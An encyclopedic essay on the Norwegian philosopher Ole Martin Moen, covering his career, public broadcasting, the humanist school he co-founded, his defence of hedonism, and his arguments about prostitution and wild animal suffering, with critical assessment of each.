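# Ole Martin Moen: the career and work of a Norwegian philosopher of value and applied ethics

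## Education, university posts and public work in Norway

Ole Martin Moen (born 1985) is a Norwegian philosopher who works on value theory, the study of what is good or bad and what makes it so, and applied ethics, the study of particular moral questions, such as whether a doctor may help a patient to die. He has been a full professor in a faculty of health sciences at Oslo Metropolitan University (OsloMet) since 2020. His articles in English include a defence of hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, and many papers on subjects such as prostitution and the suffering of wild animals. Norwegians probably know him better from the radio.

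Many descriptions still place him at the University of Oslo, where he took his doctorate and stayed on as a researcher until 2021. The blurb for *Episode #51* of the podcast *Philosophical Disquisitions* describes him as a research fellow in Oslo and head of a $1 million project. Some online biographies still list that project as current, though it ended in 2022. His CV calls him a professor of bioethics, his homepage calls him a "philosophy professor" and Norwegian sources call him a professor of ethics, but these titles all refer to the same job.

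### From the history of ideas to philosophy

Moen's first degree was in the history of ideas, not philosophy. His CV, last updated in July 2024, lists a BA (2007) and an MPhil (2009) from Oslo, both in the history of ideas, which studies past thought in its historical setting. In a 2024 interview with Glenn Erik Flåten for Filosofisk supplement, a student-run philosophy journal in Oslo, Moen recalled an "overdose" of contextualisation in these studies. He was interested in arguments and where they lead.

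He joined the journal's editorial board in 2007 or 2008 and stayed until he became a doctoral fellow in 2010. The editors went through submissions together, and when they were unsure about a point they would sit in silence for a minute or two, which he had never seen people do. He thinks that handling other people's rejections made him less afraid of sending his own work to good journals.

In the autumn of 2008 Moen was an exchange student at Berkeley, where he took John Searle's course on the philosophy of mind and attended seminars with the Heidegger scholar Hubert Dreyfus. The set texts included the seventeenth-century debate on free will between Thomas Hobbes and Bishop Bramhall. Hobbes held that a choice can be free even if earlier causes make it necessary, and Bramhall denied this. Moen told Filosofisk supplement that he began the course agreeing with Bramhall and then watched Hobbes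 crush the view. He remembers feeling despair at first, and later a new respect for how hard philosophy is.

He received his doctorate in 2013, after a term at Oxford in the autumn of 2011. Some sources date the doctorate to 2012, which is the date on the thesis. The thesis defends a hedonistic theory of intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself rather than for what it leads to. His advisers were Panos Dimas and Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who has defended hedonism. Peter Railton and Julia Driver, two American moral philosophers, sat on the committee. In 2013 he also completed a course in practical pedagogy at Oslo, which is relevant to his later writing about schools.

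Moen held a postdoctoral post in Oslo from 2014 to 2017. In 2016 the Research Council of Norway gave him roughly $1 million for a project called "What should not be bought and sold?", which he led from 2017 to 2022. He had published on whether people may pay for sex before the grant, and in 2021 he spoke at a public meeting on paying egg and sperm donors.

By Moen's own dating, his professorship at OsloMet began in 2020 and his Oslo fellowship ended in 2021, so he held both for a time. In 2021 he also joined OsloMet's research ethics board and the Young Academy of Norway, which has 40 seats. At OsloMet he teaches practical ethics, healthcare ethics and how to set priorities in health care. His staff page there also lists him on a completed project that studied what leads up to violence against ambulance staff and how to reduce the risk.

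Biographies mention the Zapffe Prize more than any of Moen's other prizes, but they disagree about its year. His CV gives 2020, while other accounts give 2019. The earlier year is probably right for the award itself, because the University of Oslo's newspaper, *Uniforum*, ran an article on his prize essay in September 2019. The prize, worth about $12,000, is awarded for a single essay. Peter Wessel Zapffe (1899–1990) was a Norwegian philosopher with a very dark view of human life, and he and his wife left everything they owned to the university. At his wish, the university accepts only essays of about 50,000 characters on the ethics of human reproduction, from Nordic citizens or people with a tie to a Nordic institution. Moen's essay argued that a pessimist like Zapffe has reason to favour using biotechnology to improve people. In 2021 the Norwegian Fulbright Foundation awarded its prize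 for the best paper by a young scholar to "The Ethics of Emergencies", which Moen wrote with his frequent co-author Aksel Braanen Sterri.

### Radio, podcasts and what journals are for

OsloMet lists 30 scientific publications by Moen and 114 items of "dissemination", the Norwegian universities' word for bringing research to the public. Both numbers are rough, since the 30 include a 2021 contribution to the weekly paper *Morgenbladet* on when it is right to call someone a racist, and at least two book reviews appear twice among the 114. Still, the proportion fairly reflects the balance between research and public work in his career.

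Most of the recent items are radio episodes. By mid-2024 Moen had, by his own count, taken part in more than 100 episodes of *Verdibørsen*, a programme about ethics and ideas on NRK, Norway's public broadcaster. That year he began a history of philosophy on the programme, starting with the first Greek philosophers and reaching Epicurus by the end of the year. The 2025 episodes covered the Stoics, Jesus as a philosopher, Augustine, Islamic and Indian philosophy, Descartes and the empiricists. The 2026 episodes covered Kant, Schopenhauer, the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and how listeners can philosophise for themselves. The list has nineteen such titles so far.

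He has also made the podcasts *Moralistene* ("The Moralists") with Sterri and *Ole Martin og Einar leser Bibelen* ("Ole Martin and Einar read the Bible") with the philosopher Einar Duenger Bøhn. The second goes through the whole Bible and had 46 episodes of about two hours each as of 2024. Moen describes it as Norway's most downloaded academic podcast for 2022–2023, and he told Filosofisk supplement that strangers on trains had recognised his voice from it. He and Bøhn were then starting on the apocryphal books, and OsloMet lists the podcast again for 2026.

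Moen's early newspaper writing was largely about liberalism. OsloMet's list includes a 2011 piece in *Dagbladet* on whether liberalism had failed and a 2012 piece for *Forbes* online about Ayn Rand, the novelist and defender of capitalism.

Moen said in the interview that a podcast earns an academic no formal credit, but he thinks it can still count as philosophy. He describes research as bringing something new to market and a journal article as a way of teaching professors, so on his account teaching and research differ only in the level of the audience. He added that Socrates wrote nothing, and that he thinks he and his hosts have found out a few things on air. At least one later paper supports this view. "Elisha—Predatory Prophet?", which Moen and Bøhn published in the *Journal for the Study of the Old Testament*, seems to have grown out of the Bible podcast. But the paper had to pass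 the journal's reviewers and the broadcasts did not, so research and teaching differ in more than the level of the audience.

Moen writes his articles in English and his books in Norwegian. He says that anyone who wants to contribute to philosophy as a discipline has to write articles in English, while Norwegian public debate relies more on books. His Norwegian books include one with Sterri on assisted dying (2019) and a textbook of practical ethics for nurses with Aleksander Sørlie (2025). A history of philosophy for general readers, under contract with Yale University Press, would be an exception. According to his homepage, he "recently" won OsloMet's Research Communication Award, an annual prize for bringing research to the wider public, but the page gives no year.

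Moen gives his fullest statement on academic journals in the same interview. He argues that research should be free to read online so that anyone can check it and learn from it. But a journal that gives its contents away will struggle to cover its costs commercially. He compares journals with street lighting, which benefits many people but can't sensibly be billed to each passer-by, and concludes that the public should pay. His main example of what happens otherwise is *Inquiry*, an international philosophy journal that Arne Næss and others founded at the University of Oslo. The publisher Aschehoug bought the Norwegian university press in the early 2000s, *Inquiry* went to Taylor & Francis, and a reader outside a university would now have to pay several thousand kroner a year. Aschehoug later sold *Samtiden*, a magazine in which Moen had a column, and he thinks little is left of what it was.

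The comparison with street lighting is imperfect, because Taylor & Francis can and does keep readers from *Inquiry*, while nobody can keep a pedestrian from using a street lamp. Journals are therefore not public goods in the economist's strict sense, where exclusion is impossible or too costly. There is still a good, slightly different argument for subsidising open journals. An extra online reader costs almost nothing, so a paywall shuts people out of something they could have had for free. This leaves open who should choose which journals get the money, a question street lighting does not raise in the same way.

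### Humanistskolen and the book on schools

Moen also founded Humanistskolen, a private lower secondary school in Oslo, with two other teachers. Norwegian private schools get state funding only if they qualify on one of the grounds the law recognises, which in the early 2010s included religion. The education ministry at first turned Humanistskolen down, but reversed its decision after the equality ombud, who handles discrimination complaints, found the refusal unlawful.

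Moen persuaded the ministry that atheist and humanist parents deserve the same treatment as Christian and Muslim parents, according to The Local's *Chain seeks state cash for ‘humanist schools’* (2014). If the state funds religious schools because parents have a right to raise children in their own convictions, it needs a reason to exclude parents with secular convictions, and it is difficult to think of one. Parliament came to agree, and from August 2015 the term "life stance" replaced "religious" in the law.

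Akademiet, Norway's largest private school chain, quickly saw the opportunity too, and in April 2014 it applied to open seven humanist schools. Anders Tyvand of the Christian Democrats agreed that the state must treat all beliefs equally, but he called the applications frivolous because the chain had applied to run Montessori schools only a year earlier. Akademiet's Petter Arne Alvik answered that a company willing to do anything for a licence could simply have applied to run Christian schools.

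Eleven years later, the government had much the same worry. The education minister, Nordtun (2025), in *Svar på spørsmål til skriftlig besvarelse nr. 1996 (2024-2025)*, told parliament that about 130 private schools were running or had approval on the basis of a life stance, nine of them humanist and the rest Christian. Humanistskolen, approved in 2014, is the oldest of the nine and still open. Six of the nine carry the Akademiet name, as do eight of the ten new applications pending in February 2025. Nordtun proposed requiring schools to show a real tie to the life stance they invoke. She expected nearly all the Christian schools to pass, so the rule would mainly affect secular ones.

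The original argument still holds, because it concerns what the state owes to parents, whatever a school chain later does with it. But it is harder to apply. A Christian school can point to a congregation or a creed as evidence of its sincerity, but a humanist school has less to point to, because much of what it stands for, such as critical thinking or human dignity, is also among the aims of ordinary schools. A test of sincerity can therefore be neutral on paper and still mainly disadvantage the group that Moen wanted the law to include.

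Nine years after the approval, Moen published a much broader attack on schooling, the 127-page book *Skolens omsorgssvikt* (2023). His CV translates the title as "When schools maltreat children". He had already given a talk or interview called "School is brutal" in 2019, written a column in 2020 that looked back from an imagined future in which schools no longer exist, and published a chapter, also titled *Skolens omsorgssvikt* (2022), in an anthology on the purpose of school. Norwegians normally use the word *omsorgssvikt*, literally a failure of care, about parents, and in the book Moen considers what happens if we apply it to schools.

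Berg-Brekkhus (2023) reviews Moen's argument about failures of care in schools in *Urovekkende og viktig kritikk om skolens omsorgssvikt*. Moen divides these failures into neglect, where adults omit what a child needs, and maltreatment, where they do something that harms the child. He first argues that schools neglect children. One teacher has 20 to 30 pupils and cannot respond to all their emotional and social needs at once. In an ordinary day, the staff have perhaps a couple of minutes per child for anything outside the subjects. Only 41 percent of pupils eat fruit, berries or vegetables during school hours. Six percent suffer systematic bullying, and 23 percent of girls and 32 percent of boys dread going to school.

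Moen's argument that schools maltreat children rests on stress. He counts the lasting infliction of dangerous stress as psychological abuse, and he argues that schools inflict it through grades, pressure to perform and tasks beyond a child's ability. Children react with restlessness, aggression, withdrawal or too much compliance, and schools then treat the reaction as bad behaviour or truancy. One cause he gives is the time school takes up. When it took a few hours of the day, it could reasonably confine itself to lessons. Children now spend far longer there and bring homework back with them, while adults' working hours have fallen. The table of contents from the publisher, Cappelen Damm, lists further causes, including the teaching profession's monopoly, coercion that nobody notices any more and pupils' weak legal protection. About half the book is advice to politicians, health workers,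 teachers, parents and pupils.

The figures support only part of this. A bullying rate of six percent shows that schools fail those pupils, but not that the system neglects children in general. The figure for fruit and vegetables means little unless we know what the same children eat at home. The point about staffing is stronger, because it applies to every class of normal size and because children have little choice about being there. Whether it amounts to *omsorgssvikt* depends on the threshold used. In Berg-Brekkhus's summary, the gap between what children need and what they get must be lasting and wide enough to endanger their health or development. Moen grants that many children do well at school and considers whether he is exaggerating, but he concludes that he is not and that schools must change dramatically and soon.

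Berg-Brekkhus, who trains teachers in western Norway, calls the book brave and necessary but rejects Moen's claim that failures of care are a "blind spot" in the school field and that education as an academic discipline in Norway looks at children too much from the school's point of view. She replies that the discipline has warned for years about testing regimes and the influence of the OECD, and that Moen cites some of those warnings himself. She is right about the literature, but criticizing testing falls short of Moen's claim that an ordinary school day can meet the definition of neglect. She stresses that he blames the system and praises the teachers, and worries that readers in schools will miss this and become defensive. Her remedy is to give her discipline a much larger place in teacher training, which would strengthen the profession whose monopoly Moen lists among the causes.

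## The case for hedonism

Moen's doctoral thesis is about what makes anything good at all. Most good things are good because of what they lead to. Money buys food, for example, and food keeps us healthy. Philosophers call this instrumental value, as opposed to intrinsic value. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure has intrinsic value. It is a form of value monism, which holds that there is only one kind of intrinsic value. Pluralists think there are several, usually including pleasure alongside things like knowledge, freedom and virtue.

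Hedonism in this sense doesn't imply that people pursue only pleasure, or that each of us should pursue only our own. Moen also uses "pleasure" and "pain" very broadly. He follows John Locke and Henry Sidgwick in counting every enjoyable experience as a pleasure, including being in love and reading a well-crafted philosophy paper, and he counts guilt, boredom and car sickness as pains.

*Hedonism Before Bentham* (Moen 2015) traces the view from early Indian and Greek thought to the Enlightenment. Most philosophers now reject it. *Hedonism reconsidered*, by Moen's adviser Crisp (2006), attributes its decline to two objections. One is that hedonism is a philosophy fit for swine, because it reduces all value to a common denominator. The other is the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device for giving people any experiences they like. Moen's thesis, *Because it feels good* (2012),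 defends hedonism against these and several other objections. Moen's articles develop the thesis's main arguments.

### Whether pleasure is one thing

Being massaged, scoring a goal and listening to Rachmaninoff feel very different, and it's hard to find anything common to the feelings themselves. The philosopher Fred Feldman contrasts the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer. If such pleasures have nothing in common, "pleasure" is just a label for a range of different experiences, and hedonism has many goods rather than one. There would also be no common scale for weighing one pleasure against another. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity objection.

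Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, grants that pleasures are very diverse, but he thinks we can't give up the intuition that they also have something in common. Children don't need rules to work out what is pleasant, and everyone ranks pleasures. Eating bread, for example, is nicer than eating flour and less nice than eating cookies. A single activity can also move along the scale. The first four slices of bread are pleasant, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and stuffing in more after the seventh is painful.

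One way to reconcile the two intuitions is what Moen calls response theory, on which an experience is a pleasure because we want it to continue, and a pain because we want it to stop. Pleasures can then feel completely different and still have our reaction in common. Moen thinks this reverses the order of explanation. We want pancakes because they taste good, and if tasting good just meant being wanted, we would be saying that we want pancakes because we want them. A response theorist can partly answer this by saying that I want pancakes now because I expect to want the taste while I'm having it. But the theorist can't say, as most people would, that we want the taste because it feels good. Moen also points out that someone can be pleasantly surprised before having had time to form any desire, though the theorist can reply that the wanting begins with the experience.

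Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, thought that what pleasures have in common is a separate sensation. On Moen's reading of him, every experience is accompanied by a sensation of some level of pleasure or pain, as if an inner gauge turned every input into one number. Moen collects several objections. When you jam a finger, you feel one thing, pain in the finger, and not a neutral sensation plus a drop in your general level. If you eat a chocolate bar while pinching yourself, you can feel mild pleasure and mild pain at the same time, which a single gauge could not register. And a separate sensation of pleasure ought to distract us from what we are doing, whereas great pleasure usually draws us further into it.

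Moen's own answer is dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are opposite ends of one dimension along which experiences vary. He takes his best illustration from Shelly Kagan, one of several philosophers who had hinted at the view before him. Loudness is a dimension along which sounds vary, not a kind of sound or an extra sound that accompanies the others. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirping are nothing alike, but each has a volume, so we can say which is louder. Likewise, ice cream and a detective story give very different pleasures, but a person can enjoy the story more, and a toothache would fall below zero on the same scale. The view also explains why the taste of coffee can disgust a child and please the same person twenty years later. The taste stays the same while its place on the scale changes, just as the same tune can be played loudly or softly.

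Moen doesn't commit to the claim that every experience has a place on the scale, partly because it's unclear how an experience at zero would differ from one that isn't on the scale. He doubts that the feeling of being burned could ever be pleasant, so there may be limits to how far a sensation can move along it. He also has no account of what gives an experience its tone, but he offers an evolutionary argument, which he calls speculative, that consciousness could only have helped our ancestors survive by guiding action, and that it could only guide action if experiences felt good or bad from the start.

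The comparison with loudness shows that very different experiences can share a dimension, but it doesn't show that pleasures do. Moen complains that Aaron Smuts, who says that pleasures simply feel good, can only tell a sceptic to look and feel. But a sceptic who looks and finds no common feeling may find no common dimension either. The rankings don't settle this, since a response theorist would expect us to rank pleasures the same way by how strongly we want them. I may also know that I enjoy the story more than the ice cream without knowing how much more, and a hedonist who wants to add up the pleasure in a life needs to know something like how much.

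Moen's case therefore rests largely on the failures of the other two theories, but his paper doesn't consider the hybrid theories some philosophers now defend, in which pleasure is partly a feeling and partly an attitude. Labukt (2012) supports Moen's side in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, arguing that neither introspection nor science provides clear evidence that pleasures lack a common feel. This claim is more modest than Moen's and easier to defend, and it may be all a hedonist needs to withstand the heterogeneity objection.

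### Why pleasure is good in itself

In *An Argument for Hedonism*, Moen (2016) divides the view into two premises and defends them separately. The first, P1, is that pleasure is intrinsically valuable and pain intrinsically disvaluable. The second, P2, is that nothing else is intrinsically valuable or disvaluable. P1 is less controversial. As Pummer (2017) observes, most pluralists accept that pleasure is good for people in its own right, and disagree with hedonists only about whether anything else is too.

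Moen defends P1 by considering common objections to it. In *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (2012), an article on Ayn Rand, he had explained why a more direct proof is hard to find. We value prosperity for the sake of food and clothes, and food and clothes for the sake of avoiding hunger and cold. The chain has to end in something good in itself, because otherwise nothing in it would be good. But we can't justify the last link as we justify the others, by pointing to what it leads to, because then it wouldn't be the last.

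Rand thought that the chain ends in life, and hers was the first rival account that Moen examined at length in an article. She imagined an indestructible robot and claimed that it could have no values because it would have nothing to lose. Moen replies with two robots of his own. One can be destroyed but feels nothing, and it is hard to see why anything it did would matter to it. The other can't be destroyed but has the full range of human emotions. It would be very sad if its house burned down, so it has a reason not to burn the house down. Having values therefore depends on the ability to feel.

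He then borrows an example from Labukt. You are about to have surgery and can buy anaesthetics for $5. Without them the pain will be excruciating, but the nurses will strap you down, the surgeon will wear earplugs, the operation will go equally well, and you will have no psychological problems afterwards. You still have an obvious reason to pay. This is a strong argument for the half of P1 that concerns pain, because Moen has ruled out any further harm the pain might cause. In another of his cases, a condemned prisoner can choose between a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days. If life were the ultimate value, the prisoner should choose crucifixion because he would live longer.

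Moen doesn't reject Rand's view entirely. He thinks she may well be right to distinguish the purpose of ethics, which she took to be happiness, from its standard, which she took to be life. People may have to aim at living well in order to be happy, just as an archer sometimes has to aim above the bull's-eye to hit it. Cases like that of the anaesthetics count only against someone who, like Rand on the usual reading, gives happiness no independent weight, since a pluralist would buy the anaesthetics too.

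### The other goods on the list

Moen supports P2 with what the thesis calls the cluster challenge. Knowledge, freedom and virtue seem to have little in common, but they all tend to produce pleasure or prevent pain. Knowledge helps us cure diseases, freedom lets us choose what we enjoy, and honest people are easier to live with. If such things were good apart from pleasure, it would be odd that pluralists' lists of intrinsic goods contain so little that is useless or makes us miserable. Hedonists have a simple explanation, which is that we value these things for their effects on our experience. Pluralists have to find another explanation or accept that the pattern is a large coincidence.

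The obvious reply is that a thing can be both useful and good in itself. Hedonists have to agree, since they think a good mood helps people work and is also worth having for its own sake. The cluster challenge is therefore better understood as an appeal to simplicity, since it can't prove that knowledge lacks intrinsic value. If knowledge's effects on pleasure and pain fully explain why we care about it, we don't need to give it a second kind of value.

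They may not fully explain it, however. Suppose a widow wants to know if her husband was faithful, although the truth may hurt her and she can't do anything with it. A hedonist can say that she has learned to value truth because it usually benefits her, and that the habit persists when it doesn't. Moen's archer supports this reply, because people who treat truth as an end will often be happier than people who look up only what they expect to enjoy. But the widow may understand all this and still want to know.

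Pluralists can also reverse the explanation and say that knowledge and friendship please us because we already think they are good. Moen gives them some support in his article on Rand, where he accepts that what we enjoy depends partly on what we value. Barack Obama's supporters, for example, were happy when he won in 2012 because they had judged him the better candidate. If so, people will tend to take pleasure in whatever they sincerely believe to be good in itself, and the cluster is no longer surprising. This is probably the best answer pluralists have, but it doesn't explain every case, since medical knowledge prevents pain whatever anyone thinks of it, and it doesn't show that the beliefs are true.

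Pummer raises a different challenge for pluralists, based on what he calls lopsided lives, such as a life full of pain that also contains a great deal of knowledge and achievement. If those goods count in their own right, it seems enough of them should make even a life of agony worth living, which is hard to believe. A pluralist could answer that other goods count only in lives that are not too painful, but this gives pleasure and pain a special status that pluralists usually deny them.

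In "An Argument for Intrinsic Value Monism" (2016), Moen makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on which goods are on the list. He first considers three facts that philosophers often use against monism: values seem very different, we sometimes can't compare them, and it can be rational to regret giving up a smaller good for a greater one. He argues that monists and pluralists can both accept all three. Someone who skips dinner with a friend to hear a concert can regret missing the dinner even if pleasure is the only good, because the concert didn't give them that particular pleasure.

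The argument itself starts from a fourth fact, that a very large amount of one value can always outweigh a very small amount of any other. Moen calls this the nominal-notable commensuration principle. For example, a great gain in knowledge is worth a moment's discomfort, and relief from a terrible illness is worth forgetting one dull fact. Moen thinks only monism is compatible with this principle, because one amount can outweigh another only if both are amounts of the same thing.

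Some pluralists accept the comparisons but deny that monism follows. Ruth Chang imagines a philosophy department choosing between a very original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. The department should clearly hire the first, because she has more philosophical talent overall, and talent is made up of originality, historical knowledge and other qualities. Chang thinks that all values can be compared through a wider value that has them as parts, even when we have no name for it. A monist will answer that the wider value is then the only basic one. But if it consists of its parts, it is hard to see why it would be more basic than they are, so Moen's principle doesn't settle whether monism follows.

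Even a sound argument for monism would not establish hedonism, because the single intrinsic value could be something other than pleasure, such as the satisfaction of preferences. Moen would also need P1, which says that pleasure is an intrinsic value. Together, monism and P1 would imply that pleasure is the only intrinsic value, so P2 would follow without the cluster challenge.

### The experience machine and cruel pleasures

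In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact you were floating in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, even though the machine would give them more pleasure than they will ever have outside it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, treats this as an objection to hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

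Moen's thesis includes the experience machine among the objections that hedonism can withstand, and his defence of P2 suggests how. Outside thought experiments, people who lose touch with reality usually come to harm, and real friends and real work are among our main sources of pleasure. We therefore have good reason to guard them, and we keep doing so even when asked to assume that our pleasure no longer depends on them. This explains how people could refuse the machine even if hedonism were true. But pluralists also predict the refusal, and they can take it as it appears, as a sign that people value things other than pleasure for their own sake.

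The details of the machine also matter. Suppose that everyone connected to it shared one virtual world, where they made their own choices and had real relationships with each other. Many people would probably find this much less repellent, which suggests that they objected more to solitude and passivity than to illusion. This does little to help hedonists, since company and choice are also on the pluralists' list of goods. Hedonists get more help from Bramble, who doubts the common assumption that the machine is a problem for hedonism but not for theories on which a good life consists in getting what we want. If he is right, the objection also threatens one of hedonism's main rivals.

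Pleasure taken in cruelty is a problem for P1. If all pleasure is intrinsically good, then so is a torturer's enjoyment of torture. Hedonists can still condemn the torture, because the victim's pain far outweighs the enjoyment and because people who enjoy cruelty tend to commit more of it. Cases without a victim are harder. A dying man, alone, enjoys the thought that a stranger is in agony, but the stranger doesn't exist and the man will never act on his taste for cruelty. P1 implies that his pleasure is good in itself, and a full hedonist must add that it is as good as an equal pleasure at the thought that the stranger is well. Many people would deny both claims. A hedonist can answer that our disgust comes from real cruelty, which nearly always does harm, and carries over to this harmless case.

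In both cases the hedonist explains away an intuition by pointing to its origin, and critics can try the same with pleasure. Evolution made eating and sex pleasant because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, so perhaps our conviction that pleasure is good is only a by-product of that. Moen replies in the thesis that natural selection explains the biological function of pleasure and pain without removing their value. That is reasonable, but a pluralist can say the same about our love of knowledge.

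Moen needs a reason to trust our judgment about pleasure more than our judgment about the other goods, and his article on Rand suggests one. He says there that he doesn't choose to regard happiness as better than suffering but acknowledges it as a fact, and that as the kind of being he is, he can't do otherwise. In a 2022 essay, Carlsmith criticises the general idea that we have direct access to the goodness of pleasure but not to other values. If, as some philosophers think, the value of pleasure is something over and above the pleasure itself, then feeling a pleasure is not the same as perceiving its value. This hardly affects P1, because the anaesthetics are worth $5 whatever the correct account of moral knowledge is. It is a bigger problem for P2, because being certain that pain is bad gives us no reason to think that ignorance or betrayal is bad only because of the pain it causes.

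## Prostitution, wild animals and assisted dying

Many of Moen's arguments in applied ethics start from a judgment his readers already make, such as that casual sex is harmless or that one should pull a drowning child out of a pond. He then argues that this judgment commits them to another that they reject. These arguments do not assume his hedonism, so pluralists about value still have to answer them. In the paper on prostitution, for example, he does not choose a theory of well-being, because he thinks the argument works on most of them.

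### Selling sex

Moen (2014), in *Is prostitution harmful?*, argues that if casual sex isn't harmful, then prostitution isn't harmful either. By casual sex he means sex for enjoyment or recreation, without long-term commitment or emotional attachment. He doesn't try to show that casual sex is harmless, and he notes that people who reject all casual sex may take his argument as another reason to reject it.

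Moen did outreach work at Oslo's centre for prostitutes while he was writing the paper, and he accepts that many prostitutes are badly off. He cites a suicide rate six times the average and a 2008 study in which 72 percent had suffered violence such as punching, robbery or rape. He asks whether selling sex causes these problems. In the 1920s and 1930s homosexuals also had high rates of depression, insomnia and suicide, and opponents took the figures as proof that homosexuality was harmful. Most people now blame society's treatment of homosexuals. Prostitutes face stigma too, and by Moen's account Norwegian law kept them from joining unions, renting a place to work, hiring security firms and signing work contracts.

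A correlation is therefore not enough, and critics have to point to something harmful in the work itself. Moen examines nine arguments, and he usually replies that a job nobody considers harmful has the same feature. One argument concerns faking. Yolanda Estes, a philosopher who once worked as a prostitute, writes that a prostitute's every visible response has to serve the client's wishes, and she doubts that someone who has done this for long can "switch on" her feelings with a lover. Moen grants that the work probably makes faking a habit, but he replies that acting does too, and an actress can still keep her grief for Hamlet apart from her grief at a friend's funeral. Another argument is that a prostitute sells her soul, meaning something too personal to trade. Moen borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's reply that a philosophy professor also takes money for something personal, her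 thinking about morality and emotion, and has to stay calm while strangers attack her deepest convictions.

These comparisons show that faking and selling something personal can be harmless in some settings, but not that both are harmless in prostitution, where the seller may have to fake the same feelings she wants to have with a partner. Moen thinks that once we agree sex needn't be deeply personal, the critic must explain why it should differ from other parts of life in this way.

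Moen thinks prostitution would have some drawbacks even under better laws. Prostitutes risk disease, they can't have a sexually monogamous relationship, and sex with someone who doesn't attract them may be a considerable psychological burden. But miners and boxers also take risks, and sewer workers and embalmers put up with disgust. New Zealand's public accident insurer classed prostitution, which is legal there, as safer than ambulance nursing. The benefits he lists include good pay without an education and plenty of free time. He concludes that selling sex could be a prudent choice for some people, for example those who accept casual sex, have a high sex drive, need money and can work safely.

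Unwanted sex is a bigger problem for Moen's argument than he allows. He defines casual sex as sex that people have because they enjoy it, but a prostitute often has sex that she would not want without the money. Someone can therefore think that casual sex is harmless because both people want it, and reject the conditional without being prudish. The comparison with sewer work helps only if unwanted sex is unpleasant in roughly the same way as sewage. Many people who would clean sewers for a decent wage would refuse to sell sex for several times as much. Stigma may explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it.

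The journal ran the paper as a feature article and published responses to it. In *Comment on ‘Is prostitution harmful?’*, Anderson objects that the question looks plainly empirical, and that Moen oversimplifies it by leaving out key facts about the context in which people sell sex. Moen answered Anderson and a second critic, McDougall, in a single two-page reply, and a third, Westin, in a one-page reply called "Prostitution and Sexual Ethics".

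Moen had already answered Anderson's kind of objection in the original article. He asks us to imagine a society that treats hairdressers as ours treats prostitutes. Parents tell their daughters that good girls don't cut hair, landlords evict hairdressers, and most hairdressers work on the street or for criminals. Hairdressers would then have high rates of depression and suicide, even though cutting hair harms nobody. They would suffer partly because of this treatment and partly because only people already in serious trouble would take up the trade.

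This shows that stigma alone could produce the statistics, but not how much of the harm it actually produces. Moen agrees that finding this out would take sociological work. Anderson is right on this point. New Zealand's ranking doesn't help much, because a classification of accident risk is weak evidence about depression. Moen also grants in a footnote that several small harms might make each other worse, but he leaves it to critics to show that they do. His distinction between the work and how society treats it matters more to legislators, who can change that treatment, than to a woman deciding whether to start next month, because the stigma will hurt her whatever its source.

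### Suffering in nature

In *The ethics of wild animal suffering*, Moen (2016) argues that people who care about animals should worry about those in the wild, and not only about those on farms and in laboratories, as they usually do. He thinks most of the world's suffering takes place in the wild.

His first premise is that wild animals greatly outnumber captive ones. The United Nations counts roughly 25 billion farm animals alive at any one time. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, estimates that there are 60 to 200 billion wild birds and 100 to 1,000 billion wild mammals. Moen adds the midpoints of these ranges to get about 700 billion, more than 25 times the number of livestock. The ranges are very wide, but even the lowest estimates add up to 160 billion, so the premise can hold even if his total is far too high.

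It is much harder to say how well these animals live. Predators are the most visible cause of suffering, but Moen thinks disease, parasites, hunger and cold together cause far more. His main argument is about reproduction. If the average female in a population has 50 young a year and the population stays the same size, nearly all of the young must die before adulthood. Many starve or get eaten, and their lives are too short to contain much good. Having many offspring and caring little for each is a strategy biologists call r-selection.

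The argument assumes that young animals become conscious soon after birth. It fits fish and insects best, but Moen leaves them out because scientists disagree about whether they can suffer. Birds and mammals have fewer offspring and look after them better, though many small species still lose most of their young. Moen therefore claims only that it isn't clear that the average wild life contains less suffering than the average captive one, which is enough for his argument given the numbers.

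He then argues that a natural cause doesn't make suffering any less bad. If a rock hits your head and causes two days of pain, the pain is equally bad whether a man threw the rock or an avalanche carried it. A natural cause doesn't remove the duty to help either. In Peter Singer's famous example, you can easily save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, and your duty is much the same whether the child slipped or someone pushed it. Moen replaces the child with a puppy. The duty may be weaker, since a child has life plans and a family who would mourn, but if species doesn't matter in itself, the duty can't disappear entirely. He concludes that we have duties to help wild animals too. Many animal ethicists who reject the view that only human suffering matters still care only about suffering that humans cause, which Moen calls the "second anthropocentrism".

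Tom Regan, a leading defender of animal rights, wanted people to leave wild animals alone and let these "other nations" settle their own affairs. Moen replies that a tiger is as much an outsider to a gazelle as a human is. This answers Regan's point about nations, but saving the gazelle leaves the tiger hungry, whereas nobody loses anything when you pull a puppy out of a pond.

Singer raised a broader version of this worry in 1973, when he judged from humanity's record that interfering with wildlife would be more likely to increase suffering than reduce it. Moen answers that even if we were powerless, we shouldn't be indifferent. A poor peasant living beside a concentration camp may be unable to stop what happens there, but he should admit that it is terrible and keep looking for ways to help. Moen adds that we can already feed, shelter or euthanise individual animals, and that past interventions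 harmed animals largely because nobody was trying to spare them.

For the long term, Moen sketches what he calls the Noah's Ark Suggestion. People would drastically reduce the number of wild animals but keep members of every species in large parks, where they could prevent the worst suffering. Mass sterilisation could achieve this without killing any animals. If it did require killing animals, including some with good lives, Moen thinks that might still be justified. He imagines a burning barn with twenty cows inside. If you do nothing, ten will escape and ten will burn to death, but you could kill all twenty at once without pain. If burning to death is a tragedy for a cow and a painless death isn't, there is a weighty reason to kill them all. He offers the suggestion as an example of why we can't assume that nothing will ever help, and doesn't propose carrying it out.

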